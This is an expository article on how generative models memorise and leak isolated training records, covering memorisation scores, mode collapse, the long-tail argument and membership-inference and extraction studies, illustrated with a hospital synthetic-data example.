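# Memorisation of outlier training records by generative models and the role of mode collapse in privacy leakage

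## Generative models, outliers and the ways a training record can leak

A generative model, or generator, learns the patterns in a collection of real records and then produces new records, called synthetic data, that resemble them. Organisations use synthetic data when the law or caution stops them from sharing the originals, because no synthetic row belongs to a real person. Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) note in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* that government projects in the United States, the United Kingdom and Israel have begun to release census data this way. Companies also sell the technique to hospitals, insurers and banks. However, a generator can retain some of its training records, and the people most exposed tend to be those who resemble nobody else in the data.

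Suppose a hospital trains a generator on the records of 5,000 patients and publishes 5,000 synthetic records but none of the real ones. Of the real patients, 4,900 are older people with common heart conditions and 99 are children with a congenital heart defect. The last is a woman of 31 with a disease that rarely appears before 60, and she lives in a thinly populated postcode. No other patient has a similar combination of traits. Stadler, Oprisanu and Troncoso (2020) showed in *Synthetic Data* that without explicit privacy protection in the generator, an attacker who sees only one synthetic dataset can infer with high confidence that such an outlier's record was in the training data, while people who resemble the majority often stay protected.

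### How generators learn

A generator estimates the wider distribution that its training records are assumed to come from, including which records are common, which are rare and which do not occur. The estimate at any one point is the density there. Four families of model matter for leakage, and they differ in how strongly training pushes the model to account for every record.

An autoregressive model builds a record one value at a time, each value conditional on those before it:

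$$p(x)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

For a patient, this might mean age first, then diagnosis given age, then postcode given both. Language models produce text in the same way, one word or part of a word at a time. Training usually follows maximum likelihood, which adjusts the parameters to make the sum of log *p*(*x*) over all training records as large as possible. Goodfellow (2017), in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, pictures each record as pushing up the density at its own position, which lowers it elsewhere because the total must be one. Because the logarithm falls without limit as a probability nears zero, a model that gave the 31-year-old's record zero probability would get the worst possible score. Training therefore has to leave some density near her record, which is the only evidence of what belongs there.

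A variational autoencoder (VAE) has an encoder that compresses each record into a short numerical code and a decoder that rebuilds the record from the code. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and keeps the codes close to a standard bell curve, so that decoding a random code drawn from that curve produces a new record. Together, these two terms form a lower bound on the log-likelihood. Maximising this bound therefore pushes the VAE to cover every training record, though less strictly than maximising the likelihood itself would. *GAN-Leaks* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2019) describes VAEs as usually covering the data well, with some loss of quality in individual samples.

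Training a diffusion model means adding random noise to each real record at many strengths, up to pure noise, and fitting a network to remove it. In effect, the network estimates the direction in which the density of the noised data rises at each noise level. To generate a record, the model starts from pure noise and follows that direction in small steps until a clean record emerges. *Auditing Patient Privacy in Medical Generative Models* (2026) cites theoretical work indicating that when a model has high capacity, the best solution can approach the empirical distribution, which contains only the training records, rather than the distribution of the population they came from.

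A generative adversarial network (GAN) pairs two networks. One turns random noise *z* into records; the other, the discriminator, receives a mixture of real and synthetic records and scores how likely each is to be real. Training pulls them in opposite directions:

$$\min_G\max_D\ \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)]+\mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The generator *G* never receives a training record. It is trained only on the discriminator's rating of how real its output looks, so no term directly penalises it for leaving out the 31-year-old or all 99 children. A perfect discriminator would detect such an omission, but one of realistic size cannot in general do so, according to *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018). The paper contrasts GANs with maximum likelihood training, which effectively prevents a model from ignoring part of the data.

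### A large cluster, a small cluster and a lone point

Suppose the hospital's records are dots on a sheet of paper, with similar patients close together. The heart patients form a large cluster, the children form a small one, and the 31-year-old woman is a single dot far from both.

She is an outlier, meaning that her record has few or no similar records near it. Uniqueness is how isolated a record is, and it depends on which attributes are measured and how precisely. If the postcode is dropped and age is rounded to the nearest thirty years, her record becomes more similar to the others. The two clusters are modes, regions where the distribution concentrates. A single point is not a mode of the population, though a generator may place a small peak of density over it.

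Mode collapse is a failure to cover this variety, with the output concentrated in the large cluster. Goodfellow found that complete collapse, with a single repeated output, is rare in GANs and partial collapse is common. Mode dropping is the part of mode collapse in which kinds of record disappear, as when the generator produces no synthetic children. Authors use these terms differently. *CADMA* (2026), a method for measuring coverage, reserves "mode dropping" for regions that the generator covers too thinly and "mode collapse" for regions that it overfills. By those definitions, three synthetic children where there should be about 99 would count as mode dropping, and the surplus of heart patients would count as mode collapse. The lone point hardly affects such measures, because losing her changes the covered share of real records by one in 5,000.

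Model collapse, which is different from mode collapse, is the gradual loss of information about the real data across a chain of generators, each trained on the output of the one before. The small cluster thins out from one generation to the next and may disappear. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites evidence that such loops disproportionately damage the representation of minority groups. The two failures can compound, since a first generator with mode collapse produces a narrowed dataset on which the next is trained. The terms are also confused in print. *Context Collapse* (2026) includes competing definitions of model collapse, one of which has the alternative name "mode collapse". The hospital trains only once, on data from real patients, so only mode collapse is relevant to it.

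Readers also confuse overfitting with memorisation. Overfitting is a gap between the whole model's fit to the training data and its fit to new data. Memorisation means that the model depends on a particular record beyond what it could have learned from similar records. In the example of dots on a sheet of paper, retraining without one dot from the large cluster barely changes the density, whereas retraining without the lone point may remove the small peak over it. Van den Burg and Williams (2021), in *On Memorization in Probabilistic Deep Generative Models*, turn this comparison into a leave-one-out score and stress that a model can memorise in one region while generalising well in another.

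Their experiments support this. They trained a VAE on images of handwritten digits slowly enough that no gap opened between its performance on training and test data. They still found an image that was a far outlier under the model trained without it but an ordinary digit under the model trained with it. Overfitting, which Chen and colleagues had called the major cause of successful attacks, does make attacks easier. But the gap is an average over thousands of records and can be small while one record leaks, so a small gap is no evidence that the woman of 31 is safe. Some of the images with the highest memorisation scores looked unremarkable, so the memorised records are not always the odd ones.

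### Three questions about one record

Research on leakage asks three different things about a record, and much apparent disagreement comes from mixing them.

A record's influence is how much the generator differs from the one the same procedure would have produced without that record. *SoK*, a survey of the subject by Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), accordingly defines memorisation as self-influence, meaning how much better the model performs on a record when training included it.

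A model reproduces a training record when its output contains a copy or near copy of that record, so the evidence for reproduction is the output.

*Can an observer detect it?* The answer varies with what the observer holds and already knows, even when the model stays the same.

The hospital patient's record can change the model without being reproduced by it. Her record may slightly raise the share of young people with her disease, or of residents of her postcode, in the synthetic data, even if no synthetic row looks like her. An attacker who knows her details can still train comparison generators with and without her record and check which kind produces data more like the published data. *Position* (Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, 2026) criticises current practice mainly because a search for copies can find none even when the data reveal who was in the training set.

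A synthetic row may match the record of a 70-year-old man from the large cluster in every column, but it would probably have appeared even if he had never visited the hospital. His record is reproduced but had almost no influence, so the match reveals little about him. If the generator emits a near copy of the woman's record, a reader who knows nothing about the real patients cannot pick it out from the 4,999 invented rows, but her neighbour, who knows her age and illness, might. With a GAN, her record may instead shift the discriminator during training and leave nothing recognisable in the output.

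In *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, Dombrowski and Kainz (2026) tested reproduction directly by inserting artificial marks into a small number of medical images, training diffusion models on the altered collections and looking for the marks in the output. The models either lost a mark altogether or reproduced the entire training image that carried it. They did not place the mark on new images, as they would have if they had learned it as a general feature. Patients with rare images may therefore be left out of the synthetic data or exposed in it, which are different harms. The test is less informative about a record's influence on the model, because a mark that never appeared in the output may still have altered the model. Dombrowski and Kainz caution that failing to observe a memorised image is not sufficient evidence that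 there is none.

Whether a model reproduces a training record also depends on the input it receives. Borrowing terms from research on language models, Dombrowski and Kainz call a record extractably memorised if an attacker without the training data can construct an input that makes the model produce it, and discoverably memorised if the model restores it from a noisy version. Testing for discoverable memorisation requires already having the record, so a hospital can test its own patients' records before releasing the model, but an outsider generally can't.

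### What an attacker holds and wants to learn

At the lowest level of access, the attacker has one published file of synthetic data and cannot obtain more. Query access, often called black-box access, lets the attacker sample from the generator repeatedly and sometimes set conditions, such as "female, 31, this postcode". Even without conditions, drawing more samples makes a near copy of a training record more likely to appear. If the generator produces a near copy of the woman's record once in 50,000 rows, a release of 5,000 has roughly a one in ten chance of containing one, while a million queries would yield about twenty. White-box access gives the attacker the model's parameters, so they can measure how well the model fits her record without waiting for a near copy. For GANs, Chen and colleagues add that an attacker may know which random input produced each output and, in the case most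 favourable to the attacker, may also have the discriminator, which developers normally discard after training.

Researchers use the labels differently. Chen and colleagues use "full black-box" for an attacker who sees only output, while Ganev and De Cristofaro classify the attack by Stadler and colleagues as "black-box" although its attacker never queries the hospital's model. The difference between seeing only output and querying the model has become more important with time. Ganev and De Cristofaro report that between about 2018 and 2022, the typical provider used a model to make one dataset and then discarded the model. Newer products let customers query the model, so a test of a single released file can understate what an attacker could do. Attackers may also have outside knowledge, such as the target's details, similar data from another hospital or the name of the training algorithm.

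Membership inference is an attack that tries to tell whether a given record was in the training data. That can be harmful on its own, because presence in the records of a specialist clinic gives away the diagnosis. Stadler and colleagues formalise it as a game. The attacker names a target; a data holder draws the other records at random, then adds either the target or some other person on the toss of a coin, trains a generator and hands over synthetic data; the attacker guesses which person went in. The attacker's advantage is

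$$\mathrm{Adv}=P(\text{guess “in”}\mid\text{in})-P(\text{guess “in”}\mid\text{out})$$

which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for certainty. Publishing the real records would give an advantage of 1. Differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one record can change the distribution of a training procedure's results, puts a ceiling on it.

Singling out means isolating one person's record by a combination of attributes that only that person has. If the synthetic data lead an attacker to conclude that exactly one real patient is 31, has a particular disease and lives in a particular postcode, the attacker has singled her out, even without knowing her name. In *A Unified Framework for Quantifying Privacy Risk in Synthetic Data* (2022), Giomi, Wehmeyer and colleagues stress that singling out is not yet re-identification, though it can be a step towards it.

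In attribute inference, an attacker uses what they know about a person to deduce something they don't know, such as her diagnosis from her age and postcode. It is the hardest of the three attacks to judge, because useful synthetic data are supposed to support good guesses. Anyone can learn from the hospital's release that older patients tend to have heart disease, and can then guess that a man of 70 has it, even if he was never a patient there. Giomi and colleagues therefore run the same attack on people whose records were not used in training and compare the success rates. They count only the extra accuracy on the training records as a leak.

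## Why an isolated record changes the model more than a common one

If the hospital retrains its generator without one heart patient's record, thousands of similar records keep the model's density near that record almost the same. The 31-year-old woman's record has no such neighbours, so removing it changes the model more.

### The leave-one-out score

The leave-one-out score of van den Burg and Williams puts a number on this difference. For a training procedure *A*, a dataset *D* and a record *x<sub>i</sub>* in it, the score is

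$$M_i=\log P_A(x_i\mid D)-\log P_A(x_i\mid D\setminus\{x_i\})$$

*P<sub>A</sub>* is the probability, or for continuous data the density, that the training procedure assigns to the record. The starting parameters and the order of the records are random, so *P<sub>A</sub>* is an average over many runs. The logarithms are natural, so a score of 10 means that the record is *e*<sup>10</sup>, or about 22,000, times as likely under models trained with it as under models trained without it. A score of zero means that including the record in training doesn't change how likely it is, and a negative score means that the record is more likely when training omits it. Differential privacy with parameter epsilon caps the score at epsilon.

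An exact calculation would need at least one new model for every record. Van den Burg and Williams avoid this with a method borrowed from cross-validation:

1. Divide the records at random into *K* groups of equal size, called folds.
2. Train a model on all the folds but one, then compute the log probability of every record, including those in the missing fold.
3. Do the same for each fold in turn, which gives *K* models.
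4. Repeat the whole process *L* times with fresh random divisions.
5. For each record, average its probability over the *L*(*K* − 1) models trained with it and, separately, over the *L* models trained without it. The score is the difference between the logarithms of these averages.

Ten repetitions with ten folds each require training 100 models, whether the dataset has 5,000 records or 150,000. Each record is in the training data for 90 of these models and left out for the other 10.

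A model that lacks one of the hospital's 99 children also lacks the other 499 patients in the same fold, including about ten other children on average. Each child's score therefore includes some of the effect of removing similar children. The woman has no similar patients, so her score is closer to the exact one.

### A worked example

A kernel density estimate is simple enough to show where high scores come from. It places a small bell curve, or kernel, on every training record and averages them:

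$$p(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\frac{1}{h\sqrt{2\pi}}\exp\left(-\frac{(x-x_j)^2}{2h^2}\right)$$

The bandwidth *h* sets the width of each kernel. Take 999 records from a standard normal distribution, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, add one record at 6, and set the bandwidth to 0.1. Each kernel adds about 0.004 to the density at its own centre. The other 999 records add an amount that depends on where the centre lies, as becomes clear when the thousandth record moves:

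| Position of the thousandth record | Density there without it | Density there with it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.397 | 0.401 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.0046 | 0.0086 | 0.6 |
| 6 | 0.000000007 | 0.0040 | 13 |

Every record contributes a kernel of the same size, but a record at 0 raises the density there by about one per cent, while a record at 6 raises it by a factor of about 550,000. These figures use the average density that 999 normal records produce over many draws. With one fixed draw the contrast is greater, because the largest of the 999 values is usually near 3.2, which is 28 bandwidths below 6, and the score of the record at 6 is then in the hundreds.

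A high score does not mean that the model outputs the record often. Generating a value from this estimate involves picking a training record at random and adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so only one sample in 1,000 comes from the lone record's kernel, the same as for a record at 0. But a value near 6 almost certainly comes from the lone record, while a value near 0 can't be traced to any one record because about 80 samples in 1,000 fall within 0.1 of zero.

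The score also depends on the model. If the bandwidth rises from 0.1 to 1, the lone record's score falls from 13 to about 2.5, because the kernels of other records reach further. If a single normal curve fitted to the data replaces the kernels, the score is only about 0.6, because a curve with only a mean and a variance to adjust cannot form a separate peak over one record. Van den Burg and Williams draw the same contrast, and argue that deep generative models can behave like the kernel estimate in regions with little data.

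For diffusion models, the resemblance has a mathematical basis. In *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, Merger and Goldt (2026) start from a model with unlimited capacity that fits a finite training set perfectly. At each noise level, such a model has learned a mixture of bell curves centred on the training records, apart from a rescaling. This mixture is a kernel density estimate, and the noise level sets its bandwidth. As the noise falls during generation, the kernels narrow and isolated records separate from the rest.

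Merger and Goldt derive a local criterion from this. If *p*<sub>in</sub>(*x*) is the probability that a random record falls within a fixed distance of a point *x*, the expected number of the *P* training records in that region is *P* × *p*<sub>in</sub>(*x*). Where this number is large, the estimate is smooth. Where it is close to zero, the model's density consists of isolated peaks on individual records. The change is abrupt only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. Real networks also have limited capacity and seldom reach the perfect fit, so for them the theory predicts only a tendency.

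### Retraining experiments on autoencoders

In 2021, van den Burg and Williams tested their score on variational autoencoders trained on three sets of images, MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and CelebA (portraits of celebrities), using ten repetitions and ten folds for each. The median and highest scores were about 4 and 210 on MNIST, 97 and 900 on CIFAR-10, and 60 and 6,500 on CelebA. The scores can't be compared between datasets because the scale of the densities differs, and the two researchers do not settle what should count as a high score.

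The MNIST experiments used two training speeds. The slower run opened no gap between training and test performance, but it produced the digit that changed from a far outlier to an ordinary one. Including that digit in training raised its log probability from −178 to −97, which gave it a score of about 80, the highest in that run. The faster run did open a gap, but the highest-scoring images already had large scores before it appeared, so stopping training at the first sign of a gap would have been too late for them.

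The CelebA results show why memorised records are hard to find by inspecting the finished model. Van den Burg and Williams labelled the 5% of images with the highest scores, about 8,000 portraits, as highly memorised. Images to which the model assigned low probability were more likely to belong to this group, but more than half of the group lay within the central 90% of log probabilities. Training on an unusual record raises its probability, so the finished model can assign it a probability similar to that of a common record. A hospital that checked only the patient records with the lowest probability under its generator would miss many of the most highly memorised ones.

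Inspecting the records by eye is no more reliable. For instance, stray pixels outside the digit appeared in both high-scoring and low-scoring MNIST images. This is probably because isolation depends on the features the model uses, which may differ from those a person notices. A patient record with ordinary values in every column may still be isolated because no other patient has the same combination.

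Van den Burg and Williams also compared the score with a common nearest-neighbour test. For each training image, they divided the distance to the closest validation image by the distance to the closest generated image. A ratio above 1 meant that the closest generated image was nearer to the training image than any validation image was. The ratio was only weakly related to the score, which is unsurprising because the test compares a record with generated images, while the score compares models trained with and without that record.

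### Later measurements

These autoencoders were small even for 2021, and the main experiments took about 200 hours on one desktop computer. Repeating the experiments on a large modern generator would take far more computation, so later studies use shortcuts.

Sule, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models*, define almost the same score for diffusion models, but they average log probabilities where van den Burg and Williams average probabilities. In their experiment they replace the log probability with the model's error in removing noise from the image, which takes less computation. They trained models on 128 and on 1,024 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, then removed the ten most memorised images from each set and trained again. The models that had trained on the ten images denoised them better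 than the models that had not. The difference grew quickly at first, levelled off, and grew again as the share of copies in the output approached 100%.

This confirms that a diffusion model can depend heavily on particular images. It is weaker evidence about the effect of isolation, because Sule and colleagues chose the ten images because they were memorised, removed them all at once and did not repeat the test with ordinary images. They also derive an upper limit on a record's influence that rises with the record's distance from its nearest neighbour in the training data. This fits the pattern in the kernel example, but they describe the derivation as a plausibility argument that depends on several assumptions.

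Merger and Goldt measured isolation directly, as the average squared distance from each of their CIFAR-10 training images to its ten nearest neighbours. They then counted how often a diffusion model's output lay much closer to that image than to any other. This happened more often for more isolated images, and the effect weakened as the training set grew. Pictures of trucks and cars were copied more than pictures of aeroplanes and ships, although CIFAR-10 contains equal numbers of each. Merger and Goldt attribute this to the blue backgrounds that make planes and ships resemble one another. A record can therefore be isolated even within a common category. However, they measured reproduction, which supports a claim about influence only through the kernel theory.

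Researchers on language models use a related quantity called counterfactual memorisation. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates its definition as the average accuracy on a text when models are trained on random subsets that include it, minus the average when the subsets leave it out. *TRAP* (2026) shows that a single pair of models, each trained on one half of a random split of the data, gives an estimate that is correct on average. The estimate for any one text is noisy, though, because it depends on chance in one split and two training runs.

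All these scores can mislead when a record has near copies. *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) reports that in language models such records were on average five times more extractable, a risk that a record's influence on itself understates. In the kernel example, if there were two records at 6 instead of one, removing either would leave the other in place, and the score would drop from 13 to about 0.7. Similarly, if the hospital stored two nearly identical admissions for the woman, each would have a low score even though she was as isolated as before. Leaving out all of a person's records together is therefore safer for a privacy assessment.

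### Feldman's long-tail argument

High influence might simply be a flaw in current training methods. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that for classifiers, which assign a label such as a diagnosis to each case, it is often the price of accuracy. He defines the memorisation of a label as

$$\mathrm{mem}(i)=P(\text{label of }i\text{ correct}\mid i\text{ in})-P(\text{label of }i\text{ correct}\mid i\text{ out})$$

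where "in" and "out" refer to the training data. Averaged over all the examples, and over possible datasets, this equals the expected gap between training and test accuracy.

Feldman treats every class as a mixture of subgroups. Pictures of birds, for instance, include many species, seen close up, in foliage or against the sky. The subgroup frequencies have a long tail, meaning that many subgroups are rare but the rare ones together account for a substantial share of all cases. Many subgroups therefore appear exactly once in a dataset. Feldman gives the example of a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common subgroup is half as frequent as the most common, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 records, about 17% of the records are the only ones from their subgroup.

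The argument also assumes that a model cannot predict a subgroup's label without training on an example from that subgroup, and that fitting one such example helps the model predict the others in the subgroup.

Nobody knows in advance how common each subgroup is. A subgroup that appears once in *n* training records may make up about 1/*n* of the population, in which case it will probably recur and fitting its one example is worthwhile. It may also be so rare that it never recurs. One example is not enough to tell which is true, so a procedure that fits the useful examples must also fit the useless outliers, and even some mislabelled ones.

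From these premises Feldman derives a lower limit on the error:

$$\text{error}\ \ge\ \text{lowest achievable error}+\tau_1\times(\text{expected number of single examples not fitted})$$

The factor τ<sub>1</sub> is the expected frequency of a subgroup, given that it appeared exactly once:

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}{\mathbb{E}[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}]}$$

where α is the frequency of a subgroup before anyone has seen the data. In the Zipf example it is about 0.47/*n*. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that does not fit the single examples loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy, on top of an unavoidable error of about 15%.

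The result depends on some subgroups having a frequency near 1/*n*. Without them, ignoring single examples adds negligible error, even when the dataset contains many such examples. Memorisation is therefore justified for rare types that recur, and for true one-offs only because the two look the same in the data.

Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested these predictions in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They trained 2,000 classifiers on random 70% subsets of ImageNet, and 4,000 on subsets of CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. For each image, they compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not. About 32% of the ImageNet images had a memorisation value of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images.

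ImageNet contained 1,641 pairs in which one memorised training image clearly improved accuracy on one test image. These pairs involved 1,462 test images, of which 1,298 depended on a single training image. On CIFAR-100, removing the training images in such pairs reduced overall accuracy from 76.1% to 73.5%. Nearly all of the loss fell on the paired test images, where accuracy dropped from 72% to 45%. The strongest pairs were mostly near duplicates or photographs from the same series, which reflects how the datasets were collected more than it reflects rare subgroups. But more than 80% of the pairs were weaker, and these usually showed similar but separate scenes.

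### From labels to whole records

The assumptions about the data do not depend on the task. Patient records also contain many rare combinations, and a hospital that has treated one 31-year-old woman with a particular disease cannot tell from her case whether she is the first of several such patients or the only one it will ever treat.

Like classifiers, generators trained by maximum likelihood are penalised for ignoring a rare subgroup. Their penalty may be even more severe, because it has no upper limit, whereas a classifier's mistake counts as one error. GAN training lacks such a penalty, so Feldman's argument gives less reason to expect that a GAN must fit single records.

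The assumption that one example is enough for its subgroup is harder to apply to generators. A classifier needs to store only a label, which is correct for every member of the subgroup. A generator has to estimate how the members differ, and a single record contains no information about that, so a narrow peak on the record may describe the subgroup poorly. In the kernel example, suppose a second person of the same rare type appears at 6.5. The estimate with a bandwidth of 1 gives this person a density more than 20,000 times as high as the estimate with a bandwidth of 0.1, even though the lone record's score was much lower under the wider kernels. To serve future patients like the woman, a generator needs some density in her region, but it does not need a peak on her exact record.

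Feldman cites later work by Brown and colleagues showing that, for some natural data distributions, near-optimal accuracy can require memorising information about the entire example and not only its label. However, the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) cautions that it is unclear how far such theoretical settings apply to more typical datasets.

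*Does Generation Require Memorization?* (Shah, Kalavasis and colleagues, 2025) adapts Feldman's inequality to diffusion models, where the need to memorise depends on the noise level. At low noise, the subgroups remain distinct and many are rare, so poor performance on single examples hurts overall performance. As the noise increases, neighbouring subgroups blur into larger ones until the long tail of rare subgroups disappears and there is no longer a reason to fit single records. High-noise steps determine an image's overall structure and low-noise steps its fine detail, so by this argument a model needs to memorise only detail.

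To test this, Shah and colleagues trained the high-noise part of the model on one fixed noisy version of each image instead of the clean images. With 300 portraits as training data, the share of outputs that closely matched a training image fell from 48% to 30%, and image quality improved slightly, so some of the copying under standard training was unnecessary. With 3,000 portraits, less than half a per cent of outputs were close matches under either method, and the new method made almost no difference. Shah and colleagues did not measure the influence of individual records, and their method carries no privacy guarantee, so a rare portrait could still have a high leave-one-out score in a model that seldom copies.

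## Which memorised records appear in the output

A generator can depend heavily on a record and still never produce a copy of it. The 31-year-old patient probably has a high leave-one-out score, but a hospital that publishes only synthetic rows also needs to know whether those rows are more likely to copy her record or the records of its heart patients.

### Three predictions about the order of copying

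Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, collect three competing predictions from earlier research.

One view is that a model copies outliers first. Once it has learned the general patterns, it makes few errors on typical records, so most of the remaining training error comes from unusual ones. Because training adjusts the parameters to reduce this error, the unusual records have the most effect on later steps. Classifiers also fit odd and mislabelled examples after they have learned the general rule. Pham and colleagues add a geometric reason for diffusion models. Closely packed records can merge into one peak of probability density that matches none of them exactly, whereas an isolated record keeps its own peak, and generation that comes close to that peak ends at the record.

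The opposite prediction is that models memorise typical records before outliers. Duplicated records appear more often during training and push the parameters in the same direction each time, and several studies have found that models memorise them early. The same could be true of values that many records share. Even if no two heart patients have identical records, thousands of them share an age group, a sex and a diagnosis. A generator that has learned these common values has little left to learn before it can reproduce one patient's row, whereas it has to learn an outlier's combination of values from a single record.

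Alternatively, rarity may make no difference. Many researchers treat memorisation as a property of the whole dataset, with the model producing new records up to a certain number of training steps and copies after that. On this view, typical and unusual records begin to appear at about the same time.

The predictions are hard to test on natural data. Large collections contain hidden duplicates, and nobody can calculate exactly how probable a photograph is. Definitions of copying add another difficulty. The result of a test based on a fixed number of matching characters, for example, depends on how long and how rare the text is.

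### Typical records first in diffusion models

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues avoided these problems by generating their data from an artificial grammar. One symbol expands into two, each of those expands into two more, and after four levels the result is a string of 16 symbols. Each symbol can expand into any of four pairs. The four pairs are equally likely at every level except one chosen level, where some are more common than others. In one setting, their probabilities at that level are 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. The probability of a string is the product of the probabilities of all its expansions, so rare strings are built from uncommon pairs.

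The training set contained 20,000 distinct strings out of about 6.4 billion that the grammar allows. At regular points during training, the researchers generated 100,000 strings from each diffusion model and noted which training strings appeared for the first time. If all legal strings were equally likely, a model that had learned only the grammar would generate a given training string by chance about once in 64,000 such batches.

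The models first learned to produce valid new strings and later began to copy. On average, they copied more probable strings earlier, and the time of the first copy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the string's probability. Duplicate records cannot explain this, since every string occurred only once in the training set. Some records therefore remain more exposed than others even after duplicates are removed, because their parts still repeat.

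Copying began with these parts. To measure it, Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues looked at half-strings of eight symbols and corrected for matches that would occur anyway. If a fraction *f* of all valid half-strings occurs in the training set, and a fraction *c* of the generated ones matches a training half-string, their measure is

$$\lambda=\frac{c-f}{1-f}$$

which is 0 for a model that samples the grammar fairly and 1 for one that only copies. If a quarter of the valid halves occur in the training set and 40% of the generated halves match one, λ is 0.2. The measure rose before any complete copies appeared, and it rose fastest for halves built from common pairs. At that stage, a search for whole copied records would have found nothing.

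As full copying began, the models produced the most common pairs too often and the rarer ones not often enough, and the share of valid strings temporarily fell. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues call this bland output "slop". They suggest that the models store training strings in capacity that had supported the rarer pairs, but they did not test this directly.

The researchers repeated the experiment on 10,000 portraits from CelebA. Each portrait has yes-or-no labels for attributes such as "bald" or "wearing lipstick", and the researchers estimated how common each portrait was using a statistical model of 38 of these attributes and their combinations. They counted an output as a copy if its distance to the nearest training image was less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. Copies eventually made up 29.2% of the diffusion model's output. As before, the model copied portraits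 with common attributes earlier on average, and it overproduced common features before copying became frequent. A smaller model started copying later but overproduced common features for longer.

The one-third rule makes the portrait result more convincing. An isolated portrait has a distant second neighbour, so a near copy of it passes the test more easily than a near copy of a typical portrait. Typical portraits still came first, even though the test favoured outliers. But a portrait with rare attributes is not necessarily isolated. The model learns from pixels, and a portrait of a bald man in a common pose against a plain background may have close neighbours in its pixels.

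There was an exception in the grammar experiments. When the uneven probabilities applied to the first expansion, the models copied rare and common strings at about the same time. This setting resembles a dataset with rare classes rather than rare details within a class, and the prediction that rarity makes no difference seems to hold for it. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues caution that they may have sampled the models too infrequently to detect a small effect. When they trained on a subset of 1,000 portraits until 98% of the output consisted of copies, the relationship also departed slightly from a straight line.

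The order of copying is only an average, and it depends on when training stops. As training went on, the copies gradually included rarer strings, and one of the larger models eventually copied more than 95% of its output. A record that a model copies late is therefore safe only if the developer stops training early enough.

### Duplicates in the output, outliers in membership tests

Researchers had already found that models are more likely to copy duplicated training records. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reported that the amount of training text a language model emits grows with the logarithms of the number of duplicates, the model's capacity and the prompt's length.

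The best-known evidence for images comes from Nasr, Hayes and colleagues' *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023). They took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in the training data of Stable Diffusion, an openly available text-to-image model, and generated 500 images from each caption. If at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected a copy and compared those images with the training data. By their distance measure, the model reproduced 94 training images almost exactly, and most of these had at least 100 near-duplicates among the 160 million images in the training set.

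The search began with duplicated images, so it was bound to find duplicates. Nasr and colleagues therefore also tried the 10,000 most isolated images, judging isolation by the average distance to the 1,000 nearest neighbours, and extracted none of them. They did extract isolated images from Imagen, a larger model that was not public. They recovered 3 of the 500 most isolated images, each of which occurred only once in the training data, and 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images. So a model can copy outliers, but Imagen did so at about a quarter of the rate for heavily duplicated images.

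Membership inference gave the opposite ranking. The same researchers trained 16 smaller diffusion models, each on a random half of CIFAR-10, and compared how well models denoised an image depending on whether they had trained on it. The attack recognised more than 70% of the training images while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. Among about a million images generated from the 16 models, however, the researchers found copies of only 1,280 training images, or 2.5% of the dataset. The images that were easiest to recognise as training data looked nothing like the rest of CIFAR-10, and the hardest were all duplicates.

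Duplication makes a record more likely to appear in the output, but the model changes little if one copy is missing. Duplicates therefore have low leave-one-out scores, and it is harder to tell whether a particular copy was used. This gives little protection to a patient with two similar admissions, since either record reveals to an attacker that the person was a patient.

Better training would not necessarily stop a model from copying duplicates. Ross, Kamkari and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Understanding Memorization in Generative Models*, explain this by counting the independent ways an image can vary and still look like part of the dataset. If the model allows fewer kinds of variation around a training image than the real distribution does, it has overfitted, and more data or a better model should help. Sometimes, however, the real distribution allows little or no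 variation, as with exact duplicates and, to a lesser degree, very simple images. A model that fits such a distribution correctly will reproduce these images, and comparing how well it fits the training and test data won't reveal the problem. The remedy is to change the data, for instance by removing the duplicates.

A specific prompt has a similar effect, because each added condition leaves less room for variation. In an example from Ross and colleagues, a prompt with the title of a famous artwork has more or less one correct response.

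### The exact denoiser and the critical scale

Duplication and isolation both make a record stand out, but in different ways. López Amado, Fumero and Locatello (2026), in *From Modes to Memories*, separate the two effects mathematically. They start from a diffusion model that fits its training records perfectly. Given a noisy record *y* and a noise level σ, the best estimate of the clean record is a weighted average of the training records:

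$$D_\sigma(y)=\sum_i w_i(y)\,x_i,\qquad w_i(y)=\frac{m_i\exp\left(-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_j m_j\exp\left(-\|y-x_j\|^2/2\sigma^2\right)}$$

Here *m<sub>i</sub>* is the number of copies of record *x<sub>i</sub>*, and the double bars denote distance. Records close to *y* get the most weight, but distant records get more as the noise level rises.

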